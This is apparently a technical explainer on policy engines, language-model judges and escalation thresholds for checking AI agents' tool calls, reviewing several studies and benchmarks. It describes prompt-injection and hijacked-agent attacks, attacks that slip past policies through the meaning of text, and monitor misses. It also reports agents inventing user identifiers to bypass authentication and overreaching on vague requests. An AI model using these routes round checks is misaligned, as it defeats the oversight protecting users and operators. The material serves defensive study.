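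Sapien then compiles the pattern into an automaton. It works like Schneider's, but each state also carries saved results, and the engine may have to track several possibilities at once. In one example, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme to the accounting department and answer a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with an inbox search, and the policy allows any search terms because the agent could word them in many ways.

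| Proposed call | What the engine records |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | This is either the invoice search or the search for Bob's question. |
| Search for "Acme" | The two searches belong to the two subtasks, in one order or the other. |
| Forward email 9 | Email 9 passes the test for an Acme invoice only if the second search was the invoice search, so the engine drops the other possibility. |
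| Reply to email 7 | The engine tests this email against the results of the first search. |

The engine denies any call that fits none of the remaining possibilities. It shows the agent the failed test and its code so that the agent can try again. Sapien doesn't escalate to a person because Tiffany and colleagues didn't want to shift the work of enforcement onto users. An organisation that wants a reviewer to approve large payments would have to add that check after Sapien's.

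### A test that assumes the agent is hijacked

Security tests usually plant malicious instructions and count how often the agent obeys them, so the result depends partly on the agent's resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and could make it propose any call. They asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

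The researchers also assumed that every language-model judge gave the answer the attacker wanted, and that any gap Sapien filled from attacker-controlled text allowed everything. They still trusted the generator's first policy, the tool documentation and the enforcement point. They counted an attack as failed if the policy ruled out a tool it needed, and as successful if the policy admitted a known attack sequence. For other cases, a language model searched for a sequence that would work, and they judged the remaining cases by hand.

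AgentDojo, one of the two benchmarks, has 97 short tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking environments. Pairing these tasks with the benchmark's ready-made attacks gave 949 cases. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications but no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 attack goals that used the tools each task needed. One goal was to change a job candidate's rejection to a "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The comparison was an allowlist of tools that a language model selected for each task, with no limits on the tools' arguments or order.

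| Test | Attacks | Allowlist ruled out | Sapien ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range over four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, range over four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The allowlist did well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. An assistant summarising an inbox doesn't need a payment tool, and removing it blocks every attack that involves a payment. On Toolathlon the attacker could use the same tools as the user, so the exact arguments and the order of calls mattered more. Even so, about 75 of the 212 attacks got past Sapien.

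These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from keeping a record of earlier steps. The allowlist ignored arguments as well as history, and its generator had no second call to correct mistakes. A fairer test of record-keeping would use a stateless policy that sets limits on arguments such as amounts and recipients, as the shop's $100 rule does.

### The cost in tasks and time

On AgentDojo, agents under Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. With the allowlist, they completed up to two fewer. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. On the 20-task subset, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

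Most of the lost tasks involved a policy based on a wrong guess about the data. One policy required the user's wording, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 denials were followed by an allowed call, because the engine had usually blocked the one change the task required and the agent had no other way to make it.

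Checks don't always reduce the number of completed tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that small Python checks on tool arguments and database records can raise it, because they stop the agent from making wrong changes it can't repair. One run under Sapien also succeeded where the unrestricted agent ran out of turns.

The larger drawback was the added time. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with the allowlist and 548 with no policy. Writing the policy alone took Sapien 148 seconds, though its agents then tended to finish in fewer steps. AgentDojo's short tasks averaged 66–144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, compared with 12–62 without a policy.

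Once the rules were written, Sapien's deterministic checks took less than a millisecond per step, which supports the earlier estimate by Kaptein and colleagues that such checks add little overhead compared with the language model's own work. A shop that writes its refund rules once would avoid most of Sapien's delay.

### Attacks that satisfy the policy

Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on the meaning of text (82.1% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon). In the hiring example, the agent uses the right tool to write the right file at the right time, and only the file's text is wrong. A deterministic rule can check the file's name, but not whether the summary is faithful to the interviewers' comments.

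Ray separates rules for a personal assistant in a similar way. An engine can use exact data to apply a daily limit on transfers to one recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients also requires a person or system to recognise personal information, and either can make mistakes.

Tiffany and colleagues counted every attack that depended on deceiving a judge as a success, so Sapien may stop some of these attacks in practice. In AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal, which was only to make the agent output a certain sentence. The agent can do this in its final reply without calling a tool, so a check on tool calls cannot catch it.

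A few of the cases about meaning arose because the user had told the agent to follow someone else's text, such as the instructions in a notice. If an attacker wrote the notice, the policy Sapien derives from it serves the attacker. Rules that use earlier results have a related weakness. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that more discriminating rules about an agent's history can depend on content that an attacker can write. For example, the Acme policy compares the payment with the invoice, so an attacker who can add a false Acme invoice to the list can choose the amount paid.

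Loose policies, where the generator could have written a tighter rule, accounted for 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon and 1.8% on AgentDojo. Often the policy limited the agent to a folder when the task concerned one file, so a hijacked agent could alter the other files in the folder. One AgentDojo policy restricted which scheduled payment the agent could change but not the new recipient. A reviewer could find errors like these, but could not turn "the summary is faithful" into an exact test.

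The remaining 16.1% on AgentDojo came from unrestricted reading. Sapien often lets the agent open any page or file because the generator can't predict where the necessary information will be. One attack only required the agent to visit a certain web address, which these policies allowed. Tighter limits on reading would stop that attack but would also stop agents from finding pages the user hadn't mentioned.

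Vague requests produce broad policies. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any action on an email. If a user says "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest asking the user to clarify before writing the policy, but Sapien doesn't yet do so. It also doesn't check clear requests for mistakes, so if the user names the wrong file to delete, the policy permits the deletion.

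### Tools that hide their effects

How precise a rule can be depends on the tool. A refund call specifies an order, an amount and a card, which together describe nearly everything the call will do. A tool that runs any Python program takes a single argument, the program itself. The engine would have to analyse the code to find out whether it makes a payment, and a policy's simple tests on arguments cannot do that. For this reason, Tiffany and colleagues switched off Toolathlon's general Python tool in all three set-ups and required Sapien's policies to limit terminal commands. Their results therefore provide little evidence about agents that may run any code.

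*Tether* (2026) gives two versions of a rule against uploading a file that the agent copied from a list of servers and has not rewritten since. In one version, the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, so the engine can follow each copy and each change exactly. In the other, the agent has only a general command line, and the engine receives each command as a string of text, so the rule is only approximate. It might look for the name of the copying command and miss a different command that produces the same copy.

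Schneider raised the same difficulty in 2000. His rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending, including obscure ones. An organisation can list those ways if it gives the agent only narrow tools. The shop, for example, can give its agent a refund tool and an order lookup tool, with no access to the database behind them. This makes the agent less flexible, because it can't correct a misspelt address unless someone builds a tool for that too.

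### Facts that never reach the engine

A policy engine can't enforce even an exact rule if it lacks the facts the rule refers to. For example, a rule that forbids sharing data without consent can't work in an engine that has no record of consent. Pandey and colleagues therefore treat what a monitor can express and what it can observe as separate questions. The monitor with the least information in their analysis treats the agent as a black box. Others also receive information such as the source of each piece of data, the user's consent, or a record of who delegated authority to the agent.

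Policy engines also commonly lack data on the state of the tools an agent uses. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) observes that recent monitors could restrict an agent's actions but couldn't refer to the data that those actions read or changed. A rule such as "refund only orders that the warehouse has marked as returned" needs the current warehouse record. If the engine has only the agent's message that the order was returned, it is checking the rule against the agent's claim instead of that record.

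Agents sometimes supply false details. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models in simulated customer service invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes when a check blocked the direct one. An agent can therefore satisfy a rule that requires an identity check before it discloses an account, and still open a stranger's account. To prevent this, the enforcement point should take the identifier from the customer's login, not from the agent's call.

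Other facts, such as whether the customer's lamp was broken on arrival, aren't in any company system. The shop can require a photograph before it pays, and the engine can check that the request includes one, but the photograph may show somebody else's lamp.

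## Language models as judges of proposed actions

Some operators add a language-model judge for rules that can't be checked from transaction data alone. The judge reads the proposed action and the conversation around it, then answers whether the action complies with a rule or with the user's request. For example, a shop might refund lamps that arrive broken but not lamps that customers break themselves. If a customer writes that his lamp stopped working after he rewired it, the shop can't tell which case applies by checking the amount, the card or the order.

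### One judgement in Google's policy engine

Google offers a preview of such a judge under the name semantic governance policies. Administrators write rules in plain English, and the judge applies them without translating them into code. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, a gateway intercepts each tool call that the agent's model proposes and sends it to the judge, along with the user's request, the chat history, the list of available tools and the company's rules.

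The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. It returns ALLOW if the call passes both tests and DENY if not; it has no "escalate" option. After a DENY, the engine replaces the call with a message giving the reason, so the tool never receives the call and the agent can explain the refusal to the user.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. The agent's only rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses, however urgent the request or senior the person asking. The judge allows an email to the company's controller. Because of the rule, it denies an email to an outside investor that is copied to a personal Gmail account. The agent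 then reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts. The judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it.

Code could check the email addresses in this example exactly. The judge is useful for recognising unreleased results that the agent had put into its own words, which code could not do reliably. Google also suggests giving the judge a rule against automated refunds above $75. Code can make that comparison exactly, so the only advantage of using the judge would be that a shop could write the rule in English.

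Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security, warns that verdicts may vary because the model is probabilistic. She recommends running the policies in dry run mode, which blocks nothing, and reviewing the verdicts before enforcing the policies. She also advises customers to put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the earnings date, into the agent's instructions. Without the date, the judge can't determine whether the results are still secret. The engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them.

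### Giving the model a smaller task

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract facts and coded rules to allow or deny each call. The model answers narrow questions, such as whether an email address came from the user or from a document the agent read, by choosing from a fixed list of answers. A language model also drafts the rules, and people review them. Before the rules are used, a solver searches for a combination of answers that would make them violate a stated safety requirement.

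The researchers tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark where agents must follow some third-party instructions while ignoring malicious ones. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in 3.6–11.1% of cases without a defence and in at most 0.7% with ActGov. On AgentDojo, the rate fell from 3.1–6.9% to zero. The rules also stopped some legitimate work, so when there was no attack, agents completed 4 to 14 percentage points fewer tasks on AgentDojo and up to 17 points fewer on AgentDyn.

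The rules transferred badly to unfamiliar tasks. An agent completed 60% of AgentDyn's tasks with rules developed on that benchmark, but only 10% with rules developed on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore have to develop new rules when an agent received a different set of tools. No attack succeeded in either direction of the transfer test, largely because the rules blocked so much. The coded rules can't correct the model's extraction errors, such as labeling an attacker's address as the user's.

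*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the rule itself as a Python function, along with a formal statement of what must be true before and after the function runs. Automated tests run the function on examples, and a verification program then tries to prove that it always satisfies the statement. If the proof fails, the model revises its work. As with AWS's proofs about Cedar, a successful proof doesn't show that the statement expresses what the operator wanted. Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to check this. At runtime, a model still reads the agent's data and fills in the function's arguments.

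The VeriGuard paper tests its system on Agent Security Bench, which includes attacks through the user's prompt, tool results and the agent's memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 51.9% of the time without a defence and never with VeriGuard. An ordinary language-model judge that received the same information also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks with that judge, compared with 63.3% with VeriGuard. VeriGuard's average task completion was higher with the other three models too.

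VeriGuard's verified code may not be the main reason it outperforms a plain judge. In a separate comparison of ways to respond to a violation, its agents completed only 38.1% of tasks when the system blocked the whole offending action. They completed 63.3% when it stopped only the offending tool call, told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan. A plain judge that gave the same feedback might close much of the gap.

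An agent can violate a policy by skipping a step, and a check on the final action may catch this too late. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a model to turn a written policy into a workflow graph, which shows the required steps and the permitted moves between them. After each user message, a verifier model finds the first incomplete step and prompts the agent to do it. The verifier authorises a change to the customer's records only when the earlier steps are complete. It accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool has returned them, so a customer can't satisfy a requirement just by claiming to meet it.

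The test used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same researchers, checks only calls that change records.

| Domain | Tasks | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
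| Retail | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The retail gain is not statistically significant. The telecom gain is large because the telecom policy prescribes long sequences of diagnosis and repair, in which the agent can make a mistake well before it changes a record. Giving the agent the graph without a verifier helped much less. On a 40-task telecom subset, the agent completed 32.5% of tasks with the graph alone and 67.5% with the full system.

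PolicyGuide blocks the first unauthorised change after each user message, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it. Kang and colleagues describe this version as advisory, so an operator with a firm prohibition would also need a check written in code.

### Do the verdicts help, or only the second try?

An agent might do better under a judge simply because a refusal makes it reconsider. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested this with JevAct, a decision gate that holds selected actions, including every call that changes a record. Code checks facts in the tool records, such as dates and amounts. Questions about the conversation, such as whether the user confirmed the details, go to a decision model, which returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. The gate accepts "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

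In a single run of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 50% without the gate and 72% with it. It completed 68% with only the code checks and 57% with only the decision model's questions. When the gate sent back every change once, GPT-4.1 again completed 50%. So the content of the checks mattered for this agent, and the code checks provided most of the benefit. But for another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending back every change, or a random selection, improved results as much as the full gate did.

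JevAct also improved all eight agents on the telecom tasks. On average, the share of tasks they completed in all three runs rose by 16.9 percentage points. This gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers.

The paper shows two limits on what JevAct can enforce. After rejecting two versions of a record change, the gate lets the third through unchecked. Of 101 incorrect calls in a labelled set, 42 passed all of the gate's questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy but not the customer's request, so an agent could book the wrong flight while complying with every company rule. Google's separate check against the user's request is meant to catch this kind of error.

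### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has measured a judge on actions from everyday work. Its programming agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked the user to approve most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a model decides instead. Fixed rules let through low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For everything else, the judge first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to err towards blocking. The judge reasons about the case at length and makes a final decision only if this first answer is "block".

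If the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision passes to a person. Anthropic measured both kinds of error:

| Test set | Error | Quick answer alone | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised | action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
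| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removes most of the needless blocks but also allows some actions that the quick answer would have stopped. The 17% is about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came only from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and those may be harder for a judge to catch too.

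In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the judge took this to cover a command that overwrites the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions to fix this but found no version whose benefit justified the other errors it caused.

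Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test, in which the judge blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%. Paid testers who saw the same commands as approval requests stopped 143. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the judge with artificial cases. The miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository was public.

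The same article reports that none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge works, because only 0.09% of such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or other added safeguards.

Ambiguous requests can produce much higher error rates. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment that placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond the user's permission. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Fixed rules let some of the missed actions through before they reached the judge, but the miss rate was still 70.3% among the 160 actions of the kind that does go to the judge. This is a second-hand account, and another Claude model did the initial grading, with human verification.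 The figures don't contradict Anthropic's, since everyday requests are rarely this ambiguous, but an operator whose users give vague instructions shouldn't count on a 17% miss rate.

### Whether a decision has to be repeatable

Kaptein and colleagues exclude language models from making the policy decision because an auditor must be able to rerun it and get the same answer. A shop that refuses one customer's refund on Monday and grants an identical request on Tuesday can't point to a rule that explains the difference. Zhang and colleagues take the same position for security reasons. A model's reasoning can go wrong in many ways, so they confine it to narrow questions where there is less room for error. Operators can't eliminate variation in a model's answers just by changing a setting. Kang and colleagues ran their verifier at temperature 0, which is meant to reduce randomness, and still describe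 its judgements as probabilistic.

Supporters of language-model judges reply that a rule can give the same result every time and still miss violations. Google Cloud argues that some company policies are too complex to write as code, and most of the attacks that got past Sapien's policies depended on the meaning of text. Miculicich and colleagues cite a test on web tasks in which hand-coded safety rules caught 58% of violations, while VeriGuard caught 99% or more. But code also makes VeriGuard's final decision, using facts that a model has extracted, so the result supports letting a model read the text but not necessarily letting it make the decision.

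The two positions are easier to reconcile if the log records the judge's answer separately from the decision. A coded rule could allow a refund only if it is below $100 and the judge has answered that the lamp arrived broken. An auditor can then rerun the rule with the recorded answer and get the same decision. To examine the answer itself, the auditor can submit the case to the judge several times and see how often the answer changes.

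Reproducing a verdict requires the full input and the exact version of the model. *Think Before You Act* tested three sizes of the same decision model on 609 identical cases. The medium-sized model disagreed with the largest on 3.0% of decisions, and the smallest disagreed with the largest on 9.4%. A shop whose supplier replaces the judge's model could see similar changes in verdicts without changing any rule. Google's engine logs written reasons for its verdicts, which can help a reviewer spot a misreading, but these are also a model's output and don't prove what caused the verdict.

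The refund rule above also limits the damage from a wrong answer, because the judge, like Sapien's, can only narrow what the code permits. If the judge wrongly rejects a valid claim, the customer may have to complain, but a persuasive message can't get a $240 refund past the $100 limit.

### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

A judge model is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose an agent proposes 50 wrong refunds in a month, and the judge misses one wrong refund in ten. If the two models' errors are unrelated, about 5 wrong refunds get through. But if 20 of the 50 come from a sentence in the refund policy that both models misread, all 20 get through, along with about 3 of the other 30.

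The agent and the judge can make the same mistake for several reasons. They may be the same model, as in PolicyGuide's tests, or have been trained on similar data. They may also read the same misleading text. A planted instruction that causes the agent to delete a folder could also lead the judge to classify the deletion as legitimate, and the agent's own explanation can mislead the judge in the same way.

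Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and the tools' results from its judge, which receives only the user's messages and the proposed calls. Including the withheld material made the judge worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's permission, but without it the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. Google's judge receives the chat history, so planted text that enters the history might influence it.

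Withholding text from the judge doesn't help when the agent and the judge both misunderstand the user. In the cases Anthropic's judge missed, the agent treated a vague request as permission for a drastic action, and the judge, also a Claude model, agreed.

Choosing a judge from another company might help, but the evidence is weak. *Think Before You Act* tried several judges on the airline tasks. When GPT-4.1 judged its own proposals, it completed 67.3% of tasks, compared with 68.0–72.0% under three other general-purpose models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged itself, it completed 65.3%, within the range of 64.7–66.0% under the other three. With 50 tasks and three runs each, these differences are too small to show whether self-judging hurts performance.

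A different type of model may not be enough either. The same paper cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch, which found that a decision model and ordinary language-model judges made overlapping errors when grading finished work. Coded checks fail for other reasons. A check that compares a refund with the order record can fail if the record is wrong, but the wording of a customer's message can't change the result.

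## How the threshold for escalation is set

Somebody had to choose both the 5% limit that JevAct applies to its decision model's probabilities and the shop's $100 threshold for refunds. Setting the refund threshold too low fills reviewers' time with harmless refunds, while setting it too high lets wrong refunds go out unreviewed.

### Amounts, counts and probabilities

An operator can set a threshold on an amount, a count or an estimated probability. The engine has the exact amount of a refund as soon as the agent proposes it. The amount shows how much the shop could lose, but not how likely the loss is.

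A count, such as the number of refunds to one customer this week, is also exact if the records are complete, but a limit on it can catch legitimate work that happens to be repetitive. For example, an agent that checks a delivery every minute would soon reach a limit of three identical requests in five minutes. *Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a specification for checking agents' actions, therefore advises operators to match such limits to the bursts of requests that legitimate agents normally produce.

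The probability that a proposed action is wrong has to be estimated from a model or from past cases, and the estimate may be poor. If the estimate is good, an operator can work out the threshold from costs.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action goes through, c the cost of a review, and r the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches. If the engine allows the action, the expected loss is pL. If it escalates, the shop pays c for the review and still loses L whenever the action is wrong and the reviewer misses it. The expected cost is then c + p(1 − r)L. Escalation is cheaper when

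c + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to

p > c / (rL).

Suppose a review costs $4, a wrong refund costs the shop $80, and reviewers catch three quarters of wrong refunds. The threshold is 4 / (0.75 × 80), or about 0.067.

| Probability that the refund is wrong | Expected cost if allowed | Expected cost if escalated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 1/15 (about 0.067) | $5.33 | $5.33 |
| 0.10 | $8.00 | $6.00 |

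A refund with a 90% chance of being correct should therefore still go to a person. The threshold depends heavily on how many wrong refunds the reviewers catch. If they caught only a quarter, it would rise to 0.20. If they caught the same share as Anthropic's paid testers did when stopping dangerous commands (143 of 1,053), it would be about 0.37.

The same formula gives a limit on amounts. If every refund is equally likely to be wrong, and the shop loses the full amount of each wrong one, a review is worthwhile when the amount exceeds c/(rp). If one refund in twenty is wrong, that limit is about $107, so the shop's $100 rule would be close to right. If one in a hundred is wrong, the limit is about $533.

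### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The cost rule comes from the reject rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Chow's rule is for classifiers, programs that assign items to categories, that can decline to answer for a known penalty. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two categories. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the classifier should answer only when one category has a probability above 0.8.

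For the shop, Chow's rule means escalating when p is above c/L, which is 0.05 in the example. The rule has no r because escalating a case costs the same whatever happens to it afterwards. The cost can still differ between cases, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). That would suit a shop where some refunds take much longer to review than others.

A classifier with two categories can be confident of either answer, so it declines to answer only in the middle range. Similarly, a policy engine can deny an action that is almost certainly wrong. Suppose refusing a valid refund costs the shop $30 in lost business, and reviewers never make this mistake. Denial then becomes cheaper than a review once p exceeds 0.52.

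Later work on learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to hand to an expert, accounts for the reviewer's own errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The best cases to hand over are those where the expert can help, which aren't always the most doubtful ones. For example, the shop's reviewers might catch 90% of refunds to the wrong card but only 20% of claims supported by a fake photograph. The threshold would then be about 0.056 for a suspected wrong card and 0.25 for a suspected fake photograph.

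*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice. This objection matters less for cases far from the threshold because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. The shop would review a refund with either a 20% or a 40% chance of being wrong, so it doesn't need to tell those apart, but it does need to distinguish 5% from 10%.

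The 2018 paper also mentions a method that caps the share of cases a classifier may decline. The shop needs a similar cap if its staff can review only 50 refunds a day. It should escalate the refunds with the largest expected saving, prL − c, which may not be the ones most likely to be wrong. If a wrong refund loses its full amount, reviewing a $500 refund with a 3% chance of error saves $7.25 on average. Reviewing a $60 refund with a 10% chance of error saves only $0.50 on average.

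Kaptein and colleagues start from a limit on violations instead of the cost of each review. An organisation would choose a risk budget, which limits the expected number of tasks in progress that will end in a violation, and set its thresholds to maximise useful work within that budget. The goal has to include useful work because an engine that blocked everything would meet any budget. This approach suits harms that are hard to price, such as a leaked medical record, but it needs accurate probabilities as much as the cost rule does.

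### Costs that the rule omits

The formula leaves out the cost of delay. If holding a refund for a reviewer costs the shop $2 in complaints and follow-up messages, the cost of escalation rises from $4 to $6 and the threshold from 0.067 to 0.10.

It also assumes that reviewers never refuse a valid refund. If they refuse 5% of valid refunds, and each wrong refusal costs $30, the threshold rises to about 0.089. Both corrections reduce the number of escalations, so an operator that counts only reviewers' wages will escalate too often.

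Losses that depend on earlier decisions are harder to include because the formula assigns the same loss, L, to a customer's tenth $90 refund as to their first.

When to escalate also depends on whether a mistake can still be repaired. Lin and colleagues argue that the probability of failure isn't enough to decide this, because two tasks can be equally likely to fail when only one would benefit from intervention. They define the intervention advantage as the gain from intervening now rather than letting the agent continue, and note that there is not yet a standard way to estimate it. An agent that has looked up the wrong order can look again, so the shop gains little by escalating the lookup and much more by escalating the payment that would follow.

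### Whether the probability can be trusted

The cost rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that among all actions given a probability of 0.07, about 7% turn out to be wrong. But Lin and colleagues note that a constant estimate can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If a model scores every refund at the shop's overall rate of wrong refunds, the engine will escalate all of them when that rate is 7% and none when it is 6%.

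A simple way to get an estimate is to ask a language model how confident it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models released up to mid-2025, using a plan registered in advance. The models reported 88% confidence on average but were right only 79% of the time.

The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was largest on difficult questions. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and gave a probability that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest range, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the widest range, their confidence was too low, at 80.5% against a true probability of 92.0%. Because the error runs in both directions, an operator can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score.

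Models also tend to round their confidence figures. In the same test, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from models trained to reason before answering. The shop's threshold corresponds to 93.3% confidence, but if a model only reports 90% or 95%, any threshold between those values has the same effect.

Calibration also varies widely among newer models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse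 than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, since it also rewards a model for separating questions it can answer from those it can't. The benchmark's questions, such as what the fifth word of a chapter in a novel is, are also very different from refund decisions. The benchmark is still a reason not to keep the old threshold when one model replaces another.

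Agents can be much more overconfident about whole tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22%. Asking the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

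*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence exceeded their success rate under all three methods it tested. It concludes that the confidence scores are useful for ranking cases but must be recalibrated before they can be treated as probabilities.

To recalibrate, the shop can group past refunds by score and count how many in each group were wrong. If 90 of 1,000 refunds with scores between 0.02 and 0.04 were wrong, it should treat new refunds in that range as having a 9% chance of error and escalate them. Each group has to be large. If 7 of 100 refunds in a group were wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%, so the shop can't tell whether it is above or below 0.067.

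Long tasks need separate groups for early and late steps. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the tasks. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

An operator can't use a severity score, such as one from Kyvvu's engine, as p. The cost rule already includes the size of the loss through L, so using the score would count it twice.

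### Combining the scores of several rules

An action may get a score from each of several rules. Kaptein and colleagues combine them as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ),

where each π is the probability of violating one rule. Each bracket is then the probability of complying with that rule, and their product is meant to be the probability of complying with all of them. With ten rules at 0.05 each, the product is about 0.60 and v is about 0.40.

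Multiplying the brackets gives the right answer only if the violations are independent, a condition that Kaptein and colleagues don't state. The same ten scores are compatible with very different results:

| Relation between the ten violations | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 0.05 |
| They are independent | 0.40 |
| No two ever occur together | 0.50 |

Lin and colleagues use a coin to show the same problem in a task with two steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their probabilities gives a 25% chance that both succeed. But the true chance is 50% if both steps need the coin to land heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. The probabilities for the individual steps are correct in both cases, so calibrating them better wouldn't help.

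Rules about refunds often overlap. A new account, a new address and a new card may all just mean that the customer is new. If three rules that check for these each give a refund a score of 0.05, the formula gives 0.14 and the engine escalates, although the real probability may be close to 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would block, and say the tools to manage this don't yet exist.

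The shop could put overlapping rules into groups, take the highest score in each group and combine only those. Or it could treat v only as a way to rank refunds, and recalibrate it against past outcomes like any other score. Neither method accounts for the difference in loss between a missing form and a leaked customer file. Where losses differ that much, the shop should set a separate threshold for each kind of violation.

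### Finding out that a threshold is wrong

The shop can first run a new threshold in a log-only mode like AWS's. Kaptein and colleagues also advise checking new rules against a representative sample of recorded tasks before enforcing them. From one log of scores, the shop can count how many refunds would go to reviewers at any threshold it is considering. Because it pays every refund during the trial, it can find out later which ones were wrong. Once reviewers start refusing refunds, it may never learn whether the refused claims were valid. The drawback is that the shop pays wrong refunds during the trial.

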